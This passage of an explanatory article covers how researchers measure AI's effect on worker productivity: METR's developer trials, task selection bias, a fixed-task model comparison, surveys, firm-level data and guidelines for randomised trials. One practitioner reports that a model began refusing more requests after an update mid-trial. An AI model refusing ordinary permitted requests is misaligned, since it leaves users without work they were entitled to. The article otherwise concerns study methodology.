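Developers who took part could still choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% said they held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 60% of the time on three of them and 5% on the other seven. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the developer holds back the first three, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

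Some developers also failed to finish tasks after the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. Holding back a task before the coin flip changes which tasks the result describes but keeps the comparison between submitted tasks fair, whereas abandoning one afterwards can make that comparison unfair. If developers give up on the longest unaided tasks, the remaining ones will take less time on average, and AI will seem to help less than it does.

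Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some ran several agents at once. Suppose a task would take a developer an hour without an agent. With one, the developer spends ten minutes giving instructions, leaves the agent running for 50 minutes and checks the result for ten. The task takes 17% longer in elapsed time but 67% less of the developer's working time.

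METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit. The estimate was −18% for the ten returning developers, compared with +19% for the original 16. If the two estimates were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI now than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

### What METR has tried since

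METR listed six alternatives. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Randomising developers would reduce selection bias in the tasks but increase it in the people, and would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task would remove the choice of tasks. The other three options, which are observing how developers use AI in ordinary work, sending out questionnaires and testing agents working alone, do not randomly assign people to work with or without AI.

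METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task design. ("Uplift" means how much AI improves what people can do.) METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

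This design avoids most of the follow-up's problems. Nobody had to work without AI, nobody could hold back a task, and only active human time counted, so waiting for an agent did not distort the result. But it measures the benefit of one model over another, not of AI over no AI. It also used a single task, and Fable 5's advantage could be larger or smaller on others.

Choosing tasks for people is also difficult because AI changes which tasks are worth doing. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The old workload of four documents and four changes now takes six hours instead of eight, a 33% speedup. But if the engineer keeps dividing the day equally, the new workload is four documents and eight changes, which would have taken 12 hours without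 AI, a 50% speedup.

Under simplifying assumptions, the true gain in the value of the engineer's work lies between those two figures. The range widens as AI improves. If a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the gain is 67% on the old workload and 200% on the new one, and METR's formula for value gives 124%. A trial's result therefore depends on whether participants chose their tasks with AI in mind. METR suspects the tasks in its developer trials were somewhere between the old and new workloads.

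Researchers can ask workers about value directly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. But in the first developer trial, people overestimated the time AI saved by about 40 percentage points. METR's employees, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. The survey may also have attracted enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

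METR has also used data from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. The first developer trial gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because developers wrote more code for the same tasks when they used AI. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

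Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little to check the conclusions.

### Advice from people who run trials

METR's difficulties are common. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about trials in fields such as biosecurity, software and medicine. They sorted the problems the practitioners described into nine groups, ranging from unrealistic tasks to secrecy about results.

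"Without AI" is hard to define now that so many tools have AI built in. METR's first trial banned generative AI from the comparison tasks but allowed search engines, some of which use AI. Cheating is also a problem, because anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Becker and colleagues found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. Practitioners suggest lending participants laptops that block AI sites, or offering an amnesty after the trial so that people can admit to cheating and researchers can account for it.

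Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they try. Researchers can at least avoid telling graders which participants had AI.

Operators' skill with AI affects both how much they benefit and who the trial's result applies to. One practitioner expects complete beginners to gain little at first and much more after six months of learning. The practitioners' remedies include measuring skill beforehand, balancing it between groups and giving everyone introductory training. Training everyone makes participants' skill more similar, but the trial then measures what AI does for trained people, as in the lower row of the four-group table.

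Kelly and colleagues turn such advice into 33 guidelines. Several of them would help to separate the operator's effect from the agent's:

- Researchers should measure participants' subject knowledge and skill with AI before assigning them to groups. In trials with fewer than 500 people, they should randomise within sets of similar participants.
- The working environment should be the same in both conditions apart from the AI, so that a better interface doesn't pass for a better agent.
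- The main analysis should compare people by the condition they were assigned to, even if some did not comply. A second analysis can then estimate the effect on those who did.
- Researchers should name one main outcome in advance and publish their plan before collecting data.

In their guidelines, Kelly and colleagues also ask for a *p*-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. The slowdown in METR's first trial has a *p*-value of about 0.03, judging by its confidence interval, so it would not meet this threshold. In the four-group example, the stricter threshold raises the number of people needed from 168 to 284.

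Few existing trials are that large. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants. Kelly and colleagues advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better information. At their significance threshold, a simple two-group trial needs about 330 to 590 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. They acknowledge that small teams may struggle to meet their guidelines and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

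### Models that change faster than trials

Critics often object that the results of trials with people are out of date when they appear. METR's first trial tested the tools of early 2025, and over the rest of that year many developers moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in hours, but they need new participants to repeat a trial. Larger samples and stricter standards lengthen the delay.

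The model can also change during a trial, as it can in benchmark experiments. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update. If everyone receives an update at the same time, the comparison with the group without AI can remain fair, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing product. If only some participants receive it, people in the same group are using different systems. Providers could prevent both problems by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends, though the result could still become outdated afterwards.

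One reply is to make trials cheap enough to repeat. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a forum post, proposes a standard set of 50 tasks that each take a person using AI about an hour. Engineers would attempt them with each new model. This would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that with experts in fields such as cybersecurity. Using two or three engineers per task would improve the estimates but multiply the cost.

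The saving comes from estimating how long the tasks would take without AI instead of measuring it. Such estimates are rough. In METR's first trial, developers' forecasts of their unaided times correlated at only 0.59 with the actual times. But evaluators would use the same estimates for every model, so the errors would largely cancel out in comparisons between models. The size of AI's benefit over working without it would remain uncertain.

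METR's fixed-task pilot avoids such estimates by comparing a new model directly with an older one. Evaluators could link these comparisons across successive models. If people work 1.8 times as fast with one model as with its predecessor, and 1.5 times as fast again with the next, they work 2.7 times as fast with the newest model as with the oldest. The uncertainty grows with each step, and the multiplication is valid only if the tasks and operators stay comparable.

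Companies could also learn from their ordinary releases, which often give a new tool to some users before others. If server capacity or geography decides who gets it first, the early and late users may be similar enough to compare. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied related reasoning to 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared the change at firms that had just adopted a tool with the change at other firms over the same period. For example, if output rises by 30% at the adopters and by 10% elsewhere, the estimated effect is about 20 percentage points.

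Chen and Stratton found that agents made coding more productive, but longer code reviews and more requests for revisions offset part of the gain. A trial that timed individual developers on single tasks could miss this extra work for the rest of the team. However, the firms chose when to adopt agents, so the estimates depend on the assumption that adopters and other firms would otherwise have changed in the same way.

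How quickly a result becomes outdated also depends on the question. One practitioner distinguished between how well people can use a model today and how well they will use it after several years of practice, which often matters more for safety decisions. A trial with typical users measures only how well people use the model today. Trained operators in a four-group trial give some idea of what later users might achieve with the same model, though a short course is a poor substitute for years of experience.
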